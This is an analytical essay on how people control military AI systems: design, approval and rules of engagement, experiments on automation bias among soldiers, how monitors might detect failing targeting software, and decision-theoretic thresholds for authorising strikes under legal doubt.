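# Institutional design and authorisation rules as control over military AI use

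## At what points can people control a military AI system?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, suggest targets, steer drones and, in some weapons, choose what to hit. People can control these systems at many points, most of them long before anyone fires. Governments decide which systems their forces may own, engineers build them, officials approve them, and commanders limit what they may do on a given mission. Some systems also let a soldier approve or stop an attack.

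Upstream control is the control over the use of force that people exercise before an engagement, through design, approval, limits and rules. Point-of-use approval is a person's decision to permit or stop one particular attack when it is about to happen. Public debate tends to treat this last decision as the essence of human control. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* criticises that view because the person making the decision may have less influence over the outcome than anyone else involved.

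### Weapons that choose and software that recommends

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. One example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry to defend against incoming missiles. It can hit them faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for UN talks, lists the Phalanx among "defensive autonomous weapon systems". Such systems are not new. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told a British parliamentary inquiry that air defence systems had protected UK forces within set limits for decades.

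A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions while a person formally decides. One example is the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and supports targeting. The Pentagon made Maven a formal programme of record in March 2026, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

A ship's crew under missile attack has only seconds to respond, so it controls the Phalanx mainly by deciding when to switch it on and what it may shoot at. With Maven, somebody still has to approve the strike, so there is always a human decision to point to afterwards, but the approval doesn't show how much thought went into it. The US government conceded in its 2018 paper that an operator who reflexively approves whatever the machine recommends exercises "little, if any, judgment". Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's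 Red Line*, also doubts that human approval is enough of a safeguard when software has done the work behind it.

The Pentagon's directive on weapon autonomy covers only weapons, so targeting software can avoid a review that a drone would have to pass. CSIS wants the Pentagon to close this gap by extending its definition of an autonomous weapon to any software that can select targets and direct force without further human intervention.

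### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role at the moment of attack, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches them to the Pentagon's categories. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement, and the weapon attacks only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves each engagement or supervises the weapon once it is active.

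These labels describe how a force uses a weapon at least as much as how its engineers built it. The American company Anduril makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission by itself, and has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes this case and also cites the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy enemy radars unaided in the early 1990s. Whether to let such weapons use these abilities is a policy choice that someone must have the authority to make.

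### Who holds the authority, and what the law asks of them

That authority runs down a chain of command. Elected leaders hold it first and pass parts of it to a defence minister, who passes parts to senior commanders, and so on through the ranks to the operator. *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) describes delegated authority as the principle underlying this structure. Each level acts within the authority granted by the level above, and strict procedures govern any request to release a weapon. In the United States, the operational line runs from the president through the secretary of defense to the combatant commanders, who each lead forces for a region or a function. Congress also has a say in how the chain is organised. For example, the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command needs congressional authorisation,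 according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

Three duties in the law of war apply to whoever plans or carries out an attack. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

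A designer can help with distinction early on by building a weapon that homes in on radar frequencies that civilian objects generally do not emit, a method the US paper says many states have already used. Proportionality is harder to settle early, because the military value of a target and the number of civilians near it change with time and place. Sanders (2024), in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*, therefore concludes that whoever programs or deploys the system may have to bar it in advance from any strike where nobody can adequately assess those factors.

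### From policy to strike

An AI weapon goes through most of the same steps as a rifle. A government decides to acquire it, testers check that it works, lawyers check that its normal use is lawful, and soldiers learn its limits and receive orders on when they may fire. Sanders, a former Australian Army legal officer, uses this comparison to explain the "system of control" that Australia presented to UN delegates in 2019. The system has nine stages, starting with the government's strategic priorities. Suppose an army wants a drone that can recognise and attack tanks.

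Political leaders and legislators have the widest choice, since they can forbid the drone, fund it, or permit it on conditions. International law leaves much of this to each state, because no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November 2026 a UN conference of 128 states, which works by consensus, failed to agree to negotiate one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. An expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify where or when they must do so.

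Next, procurement officials can write requirements for testing or explainable outputs into the contract, which a company must meet to win it. Suppliers sometimes set conditions too, and either side can still refuse the deal at this stage. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon, which wants vendors to accept "any lawful use", responded with what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

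Engineers then choose the training data, the learning method and what the operator will see on the screen, and nobody at the front will be able to undo those choices. If the drone has learned mostly from pictures of tanks in open desert, it may misjudge farm machinery in a wet field, and it will repeat that mistake every time. If the screen hides the software's uncertainty, operators will be more inclined to agree with the software. Just Security's essay on embedded judgment therefore recommends involving lawyers from the beginning, since otherwise whoever settles the technical design also makes the decisions about legal compliance.

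Testers and lawyers can send the drone back or narrow its permitted uses. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. The US directive also calls for tests against adversaries who adapt, and for weapons that finish an engagement within the time and area their commanders intended, or stop or ask for further instructions if they can't. These rules don't set a simple pass mark. Sanders notes that it is fairly easy to count how often a bullet lands where the shooter aimed. For the drone, someone has to decide how reliably it must recognise a tank, and whether it can abort when a bus drives into the blast radius. That is a policy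 decision about acceptable legal risk, even when it is written as an engineering specification.

The decision whether to field a weapon is the last chance to keep it out of service altogether. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires top officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

From here on, the people running the operation make the decisions. A commander can choose not to use a drone, or can restrict it to one valley, one category of target and the next two hours. Time limits matter because circumstances can change after a commander authorises an attack. The US paper gives the example of a ceasefire agreed after authorisation but before the weapon arrives, which would make the attack a mistake even if the weapon hit the right target. Tight limits also help commanders manage uncertainty,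 since they rarely know everything about how a system will behave and no test programme covers every situation.

Mission orders must follow the rules of engagement, which set when, where, against whom and by what means troops may use force. These rules may be stricter than the law of war but not looser. Political and senior military leaders set them, and a commander who finds them too strict or too loose has to ask higher up for a change. For the tank drone, a rule could require a person to confirm every target.

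A person or a machine now has to select the targets. Suppose an operator sends several drones against a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes ago, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. Just Security's article on the Pentagon's definitions raises this case and finds no clear answer in US policy on whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one. The operator selected a group of targets, but the group no longer exists in the form that the operator approved.

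At the moment of firing, operators can guide a drone, watch it, and stop it if something goes wrong. These powers depend on an alert operator, an accurate display and a working radio link. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, operators chose the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal, when operators could no longer call them back.

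Investigators come last, after the strike, and can influence only later ones. Persi Paoli and Afina want AI systems to keep detailed audit trails, and operations rooms to log every order about their use, so that an inquiry can work out who did what. In the Australian model, the lessons feed back into every earlier stage. A bad strike might lead to new training data, a smaller permitted area or a court martial.

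### Which point should carry most of the weight?

Hardly anyone disputes that people should have control at several of these points. The United Kingdom told a UN expert group in 2023 that it builds in accountability from the first concept to the decision to deploy. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that at the group's first session of 2026, several states pressed for binding language on human judgment and control across a weapon's whole life cycle, while the United States resisted fixed thresholds. It is harder to decide at which points people should exercise most of the control, and this is the central question for military AI.

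In the Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, management professor Michael Santoro argues for exercising control early, before a system is used. He imagines soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van. Any white van they see may hold explosives or a family, so they may let a real threat pass or attack an innocent vehicle, and guarding harder against one error makes the other more likely. Santoro thinks leaders should decide beforehand how to balance these errors, through doctrine and law, and build that balance into the system, because a frightened person with seconds to decide will not balance them consistently. He would keep operators, but mainly to watch for signs that the whole system is drifting or failing, and he regards this monitoring as complementary to design-level control.

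The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) calls the requirement of human approval for every lethal engagement "effectively dead" after the war in Ukraine. It proposes that commanders instead be held responsible for the program they select and the areas they designate on a map. The philosopher Nathan Wood similarly argues that limits set in advance can keep responsibility clear even for weapons with no human in the loop.

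The campaign group Article 36 worries that the British approach concentrates too much on early research and development and too little on control during operations. Sanders, who is broadly sympathetic to the life-cycle approach, warns that spreading control over many people can lead each of them to assume that someone else is responsible for legal compliance. Santoro's monitors, who watch for patterns of errors, may need to see several errors before they recognise a pattern, and each error may be a strike on civilians.

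Upstream control and point-of-use approval are best understood as two ends of a range, and armed forces can combine them. Persi Paoli and Afina describe rules of engagement that would normally require a person to confirm each lethal attack, but would let a higher authority allow a warship's defences to act alone against a swarm of drones. In both cases, people upstream would decide whether a sailor must approve an attack.

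## Is a person approving each strike a reliable safeguard?

Michael Santoro argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that a person approving each strike often can't catch the machine's mistakes, though many people want human approval for that purpose. He also argues that approval becomes a weaker check as the stakes rise. When software manages traffic, a supervisor can usually see an error and reverse it, and loses little by waiting. A soldier in combat has to decide quickly on poor information, and a strike can't be reversed.

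Santoro prefers control through design, with operators who monitor the system instead of overruling individual strikes. He argues that operators have little time and often have only the information that the system has, which they process more slowly, sometimes while exhausted or afraid. Defenders of human approval say that soldiers also read context, such as how a vehicle moves or whether its behaviour fits local habits. Santoro answers that if these cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model, and that if they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition, which stress makes unreliable. A critic might add that every battle differs from the ones in the training data. Santoro replies that a situation too strange for a model with extensive data will probably be too strange for a single person under fire as well, so commanders need rules that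 they settled calmly beforehand.

Santoro rejects approval as the primary safeguard only when the operator is under extreme time pressure and has no information beyond the system's own. The claim doesn't cover an analyst with twenty minutes and a second source of intelligence. Santoro offers no experiments, but other researchers have now run several on how people treat a machine's advice about targets.

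### Do people simply accept the machine's advice?

A person approving each strike may rely on the machine more than its accuracy justifies, a tendency called automation bias, which would turn approval into a formality. Approvers may also reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable, which is called algorithm aversion. This would lead them to ignore good advice, including a warning that a target is civilian.

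In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both tendencies among about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by their shape. After five practice rounds, they classified ten more aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and part of the plane was hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

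They did so in 23% of those rounds. People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with a 25% chance, compared with 20% for those who knew least about AI and 16% for those who knew most. Participants who had failed every practice round switched after AI advice more than a quarter of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. Switching wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. Horowitz and Kahn also assumed that the public could stand in for the fairly junior personnel who would do such a task in a real force.

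A later experiment casts doubt on that assumption. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the plane against an on-screen guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these trials and civilians in 9.0%, counting trials in which the advice was right. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the researchers estimated that cadets accepted 8.3% of the wrong recommendations in these rounds and civilians 18.2%.

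The cadets and civilians were also counted as rejecting correct AI advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of trials. These rates suggest that aversion is much more common than bias, but they may overstate the difference, because the cadet count seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and the AI agreed, so the cadet had nothing to change. The 516 cadet trials roughly equal the number of easy rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may have kept their first answer because they were confident in it, without distrusting the AI. They think military training may explain the cadets' better results but can't prove it.

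Other people have proved much easier to sway. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments from 2024 in which participants had to tell enemies from civilians and then heard an unreliable robot's opinion. The robot disagreed with them at random, and when it did, they usually reversed their decision. One likely reason for the contrast with West Point is that the cadets had a guide to check against, while these participants were judging under uncertainty.

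In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers in Australia short videos in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers, and gave them a mouse that controlled a simulated gun. Their orders allowed them to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some videos carried labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of the labels were false. Neither true nor false labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees chose correctly. In one set of videos, they chose correctly far less often when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, so they were shooting people who posed no threat. Accurate labels did not measurably reduce these errors. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may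 have led some to ignore them. With only 81 participants, the experiment also can't rule out a moderate effect.

In a much larger test for *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated this difference, and the team found no evidence of automation bias.

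*AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) is a blog post that reproduces the abstract of this work. One commenter on the post pointed to another result in the full paper, that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. This fits Santoro's complaint that the outcome depends on who makes the decision. A second commenter wondered whether the participants had been more careful because researchers were watching them.

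Military personnel in these experiments did not approve everything, which counts against the common assumption that human approvers will come to approve strikes automatically. But the Israeli experiments compared people's trust in two sources of information and did not establish whether participants rejected the strikes they should have rejected.

### When does an approver reduce error?

Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. An approver who accepts everything leaves the error rate at 5%. Another approver distrusts software and turns down one recommendation in ten regardless of its merits. Forces then carry out 900 strikes, 45 of them wrong, and the error rate is still 5%. A third approver rejects 30 of the 50 wrong targets but also 95 of the 950 right ones. That leaves 875 strikes, 20 of them wrong, and an error rate of about 2.3%.

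An approver makes strikes more accurate only by rejecting wrong recommendations more often than right ones. An approver who is suspicious of machines in general will reduce the number of strikes, and so save some civilians, but a commander could get the same result by cancelling every tenth strike, whatever the target.

An approver can catch a wrong recommendation only if they have information that the system lacks or has misread. In 1999, American stealth bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, an error that Georgia Tech (2026) attributes to intelligence mistakes. A person who checks a target against the same faulty intelligence will approve it, however careful they are.

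A person can add something to a machine's assessment, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. A computerised warning system reported an American missile launch, and Petrov decided not to alert his superiors. He correctly thought it was a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles than the handful reported. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that people who ask for a human in the loop imagine someone like Petrov.

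Engineers can program Petrov's reasoning too, as Santoro could reply, with a rule that treats a tiny first strike as implausible, but only once somebody has thought of that rule. An operator can use a consideration that nobody listed in advance, or a fact that reached the command post by radio a minute ago. *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in the journal *International Security*, argues that as machine learning makes prediction easier, good data and clear human judgment become more valuable. A model may estimate from a vehicle's movements how likely it is to carry fighters, but somebody still has to decide whether those movements are the right evidence and how much risk to civilians is acceptable. Santoro agrees that people must make this decision, but wants leaders to make it beforehand. The dispute is over how well leaders can do so for situations they haven't foreseen.

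Independent judgment can also make things worse. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn say an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made those accidents more likely. A rule to trust the machine might have saved the airliner, but the Patriot crews were already following something close to that rule.

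Commanders can make approval worthless even when operators have no bias. In written procedures, they can tell staff to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants, a danger that Kahn and colleagues attribute to the senior levels of an organisation. They can also give one person too much to check. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a fighter pilot who supervises a drone and receives a list of targets during combat. The pilot may be too rushed to notice if one of them is a mislabelled civilian aircraft. Approval is only a formality when the approver has no way to check a recommendation, has no time to do so, or has superiors who won't accept a refusal.

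### What if the design is wrong?

An army that relies mainly on design is exposed to mistakes in the design. A hundred drones with the same software will tend to misjudge the same vehicle in the same way, whereas soldiers' mistakes will vary.

Such errors can be hard to foresee. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes brittleness, a rapid fall in performance when a model meets conditions outside its training data. A person might consider the change in conditions irrelevant. A tank drone trained on desert pictures could fail in a wet field. Wide training data doesn't always solve this. If engineers keep adjusting a weapon to do well at a test site in temperate Europe, it may get worse in the tropics, even if its original training data included the tropics.

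This weakens Santoro's reply about novelty. He is right that people as well as models fail in unfamiliar situations, but they don't always fail at the same time. A person may also realise that something is odd and hold fire, while a model can return an ordinary-looking answer. Designers can require the software to stop or prompt a person for help when its inputs differ from its training data, though this works only if the software can detect the difference.

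The best defence of Santoro's position is that engineers can find and correct an error shared by many drones more reliably than anyone can correct a platoon. They can run the software through thousands of simulated encounters before a war, and one repair reaches every drone. Soldiers make judgments in conditions no designer would choose. Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment in *We Shot the Wrong People*, yet his account opens with his Ranger platoon twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. But engineers can repair a fault only after somebody has noticed it, and Santoro relies on the operators to notice many of them.

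### How soon would a monitor notice?

Suppose testers expect one strike in a hundred to hit the wrong target, and a change of terrain triples the rate. After 100 strikes, about three will have hit the wrong target. But a system working as intended would make three or more such errors in 100 strikes about 8% of the time, so a monitor who didn't want to ground a useful weapon might wait. After 300 strikes, about nine would have hit the wrong target, and bad luck would no longer be a plausible explanation. This assumes that investigators quickly find out which strikes were wrong, which is often difficult in a war zone.

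Monitors may never find out whether some decisions were right. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) considers software that advises leaders on whether to go to war. If a government launches a pre-emptive strike because an AI system interpreted enemy troop movements as preparation for an attack, nobody can establish afterwards whether the attack would have come. Müller and colleagues also want emergency plans for shutting such systems down, since other processes may depend on them. A monitor who spots a failure will find it hard to act if switching the system off also cuts off the headquarters' information.

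Santoro wants monitors, helped by software, to look for unusual outputs and for patterns of engagement that drift from what the designers expected, rather than wait for wrongful deaths. If a drone that normally flags five vehicles an hour flags forty, its operator can suspend it before it attacks any of them. This would catch failures that change the pattern of attacks, but a drone that still flags five vehicles an hour could flag the wrong ones for much longer before anyone noticed.

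The monitors would also have the weaknesses that Santoro sees in approvers. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. A better design may therefore make its monitors less alert. Long use may also dull their judgment. In one of the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and carried the bias over to ambiguous cases. An army could guard against this by having some people assess a sample of targets without seeing the system's answer. This would give it an independent comparison, so it would not need to wait for a pattern of bad strikes.

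### Is the delay itself useful?

Approving each strike takes time, and the delay can do some good even if the approver never catches an error. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back, in part because they lacked the capacity to attack everything. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany fear that targeting software will remove this limit. Shereshevsky supposes that a human-led process might find a hundred legitimate targets in a year and an AI system fifty in a day. An officer who spent ten minutes on each target would get through 48 in an eight-hour shift, so serious review would slow the pace of attacks even if the officer approved every one. Shereshevsky stresses that this concern is theoretical, and he leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy less without the software.

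Delay matters most where a strike could widen a war. Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* argues that hesitation has traditionally given leaders time to weigh consequences and listen to dissent, but that confident machine recommendations can make it look like incompetence. It proposes restoring some of that delay by requiring human review of any decision that crosses a set threshold of escalation, a fixed wait for especially dangerous decisions, and independent teams to challenge the software's recommendations before anyone acts on them.

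These proposals also cast doubt on Santoro's premise that operators have little time. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile has only seconds, but a headquarters planning to bomb a warehouse can usually wait an hour. If its staff have only seconds for each target, that is often because commanders have chosen the pace. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). When commanders cause the shortage of time, they can slow down instead of giving up on approval.

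Waiting can also endanger people, including civilians, because a rocket crew may fire and drive away while an officer reads the file. Santoro's approach can allow for this because leaders can decide in advance which attacks must wait and for how long. A ship's gun could then fire at an incoming missile at once, while a strike that might bring another country into the war would wait for a minister's approval.

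## How is a threshold for attack set, and what does it decide?

An authorisation threshold lets leaders decide beforehand which attacks may go ahead. It is a condition that a soldier or a machine can check on the spot, such as a level of certainty about the target or a level of expected civilian harm, and it determines whether an attack may proceed or who must approve it.

In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Santoro describes a weak intelligence report about a white van in an area where many vans are white. Leaders must choose beforehand how to balance missed threats against attacks on harmless vehicles. Santoro doesn't calculate a balance, but decision theory has a standard way to do it.

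### Turning two errors into one number

Let p be the probability that a particular van is a real threat, given everything the observers know about it. Let M be the loss from missing a threat and W the loss from a wrongful strike. If the soldiers strike, they are wrong with probability 1 − p, so their expected loss is (1 − p)W. If they hold fire, their expected loss is pM. Striking is the better choice when pM is larger than (1 − p)W, which rearranges to:

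p > W / (W + M)

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the loss from a wrongful strike and the loss from a missed threat. If leaders consider both errors equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If they consider a wrongful strike nine times as bad, it is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9.

In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, two military lawyers, Schmitt and Schauss (2019), derive nearly the same rule from the law of war. They multiply the value of an attack's intended effect by the probability of achieving it, and compare the result with the value and probability of unintended harm. Their inequality reduces to the one above if a strike is equally likely to destroy the van whether or not it is a threat, and if destroying a real threat always brings the full benefit. They include a separate factor for that benefit because it is often uncertain. If the bombers have a second van ready, destroying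 the first may have only a 50% chance of preventing the attack. M then counts for half as much, and the threshold rises from 0.9 to about 0.95.

The rule minimises the average loss, but a cautious leader may instead want to guarantee an outcome with a set probability, such as 95%. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, also works out the best choice for this goal. In the van example, the leader would strike only when p is at least 0.95, provided a wrongful strike is worse than a missed threat. How much worse no longer affects the threshold. But the guarantee limits only how often strikes go wrong, and does not account for whether the mistaken target is a van with one driver or a full bus.

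### How much evidence is enough?

Suppose there are 1,000 white vans in the district and 10 of them are threats. The base rate, meaning the share of vans that are threats before anyone looks at a particular one, is 1%. Observers look for suspicious cues, such as a van that keeps circling a checkpoint. Each cue appears in 90% of threats and 5% of harmless vans.

One cue flags 9 of the 10 threats, but also about 50 of the 990 harmless vans. A van with that cue therefore has only a 15% chance of being a threat. A second, independent cue raises the figure to 77%, and a third to 98%. With a threshold of 0.9, soldiers may strike only vans that show all three.

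The table compares the possible policies. Its last column adds up the losses, counting each missed threat as 1 and each wrongful strike as 9.

| Cues required before a strike | Threats hit | Harmless vans hit | Chance that a van with these cues is a threat | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never strike | 0 | 0 | n/a | 10 |
| One | 9 | 49.5 | 15% | 446.5 |
| Two | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% | 24.2 |
| Three | 7.3 | 0.12 | 98% | 3.8 |

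By the leaders' own weights, striking on two cues would do more than twice as much harm as never striking, even though more than three in four of the vans struck would be threats. Requiring three cues does the least harm, but it lets almost three of the ten threats drive on.

### When 98% is not really 98%

These figures assume that the cues are independent. If the second and third cues come from the same informer, the third adds nothing and the true probability is still 77%. Software that treats them as independent will nevertheless report 98% and allow the strike.

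Cues that only partly overlap can still cause this error. A plumber looking for an address may drive slowly, stop often and circle the block, so one innocent explanation produces three suspicious cues. The third cue is assumed to appear in one in twenty harmless vans. If it appears in more than about a third of the harmless vans that already showed the other two, the probability that a van showing all three is hostile falls below 0.9.

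A second program may not add independent evidence. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain that two detectors with the same design and training data may make the same mistakes when conditions change. Their agreement would then make both look more accurate than they are.

The base rate can also be wrong, since it comes from an intelligence report that is weak in Santoro's example. If the district contains one threat instead of ten, a van with all three cues has an 85% chance of being a threat, which is below the threshold. If the report is false and there are no threats, every van soldiers strike will be harmless, however many cues it showed.

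Tests can hide this problem. If engineers try out a cue on a set of pictures in which half the vans are threats, 95% of the vans it flags will be threats. On the road, where only 1% of vans are threats, 15% of the vans flagged by the same cue will be threats. A buyer who sees only the test result could badly overestimate the system.

In practice, operators may see only a single confidence score from the software, not the separate cues. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so that nine in ten vans scored at 90% are threats. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains that image classifiers commonly rescale their raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one. These numbers look like probabilities, but the rescaling doesn't ensure that they match how often the classifier is right. If the software gives a group of vans a score of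 95% and only 80% are threats, 100 strikes will hit 80 threats and 20 harmless vans. With a weight of nine, the wrongful strikes cause 180 units of harm and the successful ones prevent 80.

Simeone proves that acting on a calibrated score gives the best average result available to someone who knows only the score. But a calibrated score may still be useless. If 1% of the vans in a district were threats, a program that gave every van a score of 1% would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find the threats.

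A program's scores can also be right on average but too high for one group of people. Suppose a program gives each of 100 vans a 90% chance of being a threat. Eighty are in a town, where 76 are threats, and twenty are in a farming valley, where 14 are. The program is calibrated overall, because 90 of the 100 vans are threats. But only 70% of the vans in the valley are threats, so strikes there fail the leaders' test even though the 90% score passes it. Commanders would need to check calibration separately for each kind of place where they plan to use the system.

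Calibration also tends to get worse when conditions change, which is often when a force most needs it. Zang and colleagues found that confidence scores tend to overstate a radar detector's performance when the background echoes differ from those in its training data. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with radar images for target recognition, especially when there are few training examples. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites research that found the same overconfidence in medical image classifiers, even after engineers had recalibrated them. It also identifies a cause that would apply to targeting. Experts may disagree about what a training image shows, and if the training data records only one answer, the software can learn to be more certain than the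 experts were.

Engineers can correct scores by comparing them with cases whose true answers they know. Zang and colleagues point out that these answers are rarely available in time in the field, because somebody has to check each target by hand or against other sources. They propose estimating a detector's accuracy without these answers, by comparing the pattern of its outputs with the mix of targets and background in its training data. This worked better than earlier methods on real radar measurements. But a sudden arrival of many real threats would also change the pattern of outputs, and an army using this method might mistake that change for a fault in the detector.

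### What the threshold doesn't settle

A threshold limits the share of strikes that go wrong, but not the number. With three cues required, a search of 1,000 vans leads to about seven strikes, and roughly one such search in eight results in a strike on a harmless van. If drones search 100,000 vans with the same threshold and the same share of threats, they will make about 740 strikes, and about 12 will hit harmless vans. Leaders who would accept the first outcome but not the second need a separate limit on the total. Some forces cap the expected civilian deaths in each strike, but that doesn't limit the total across all strikes.

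The formula also compares only striking with holding fire, but soldiers may be able to keep watching. A van with two cues has a 77% chance of being a threat, and ten more minutes of observation might show whether the third cue is present. If it is absent, the chance falls to 26%.

Santoro leaves the choice of W and M to leaders, and that choice has large effects. If they decided that a wrongful strike was three times as bad as a missed threat, rather than nine times, the threshold would drop to 0.75 and two cues would be enough to justify a strike. A force that switched from three cues to two would hit 8.1 threats per 1,000 vans instead of 7.3, and about twenty times as many harmless vans.

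If leaders don't choose the threshold for attack, engineers may set it without noticing. The radar detectors in the study by Zang and colleagues report whichever answer is most probable. A targeting program that did this with two possible answers, threat or harmless, would have a threshold of 0.5. That threshold implies that killing a harmless family is no worse than missing a threat.

### Can a number express legal doubt?

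Additional Protocol I requires attackers, in case of doubt, to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that objects such as homes and schools are not in military use. The protocol doesn't specify how much doubt rules out an attack. Schmitt and Schauss report that its drafters debated the question in the 1970s and left it open. The British military manual applies the presumption only in cases of "substantial doubt", and adds that the presumption doesn't override a commander's duty to protect the troops.

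Many lawyers accept that the required certainty should vary with the situation, as it does in the formula. A soldier may need less certainty to fire at what looks like an enemy tank in open battle than at a man digging beside a road. Schmitt and Schauss argue that attackers may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. The legal scholar Adil Haque, whose work they discuss, would also let the standard vary, but he would always require the evidence that someone is a lawful target to clearly outweigh the evidence that they aren't.

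The white van example shows why that minimum matters. Suppose each bomb would kill 30 people and each wrongful strike would kill a family of five. If leaders count only deaths, M is six times W, and the threshold falls to one in seven, or about 14%. A single cue now meets the threshold. Soldiers who struck every van with that cue would stop nine bombs and save 270 people, while killing about 250 people in harmless vans. Striking would therefore save more people than it killed, even though about 85% of the vans struck would be harmless. It is hard to see how an attacker could do this and still presume that people are civilians in case of doubt.

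Haque's explanation is that killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop someone else from killing one. Leaders could reflect this by giving W a much higher value, or they could set a minimum that no military benefit can override. The second option is safer, because a frightening enough estimate of M can outweigh any fixed value of W. Schmitt and Schauss object that Haque brings moral philosophy into the law. They agree that speculation can never justify an attack, but decline to say how much more certainty is enough.

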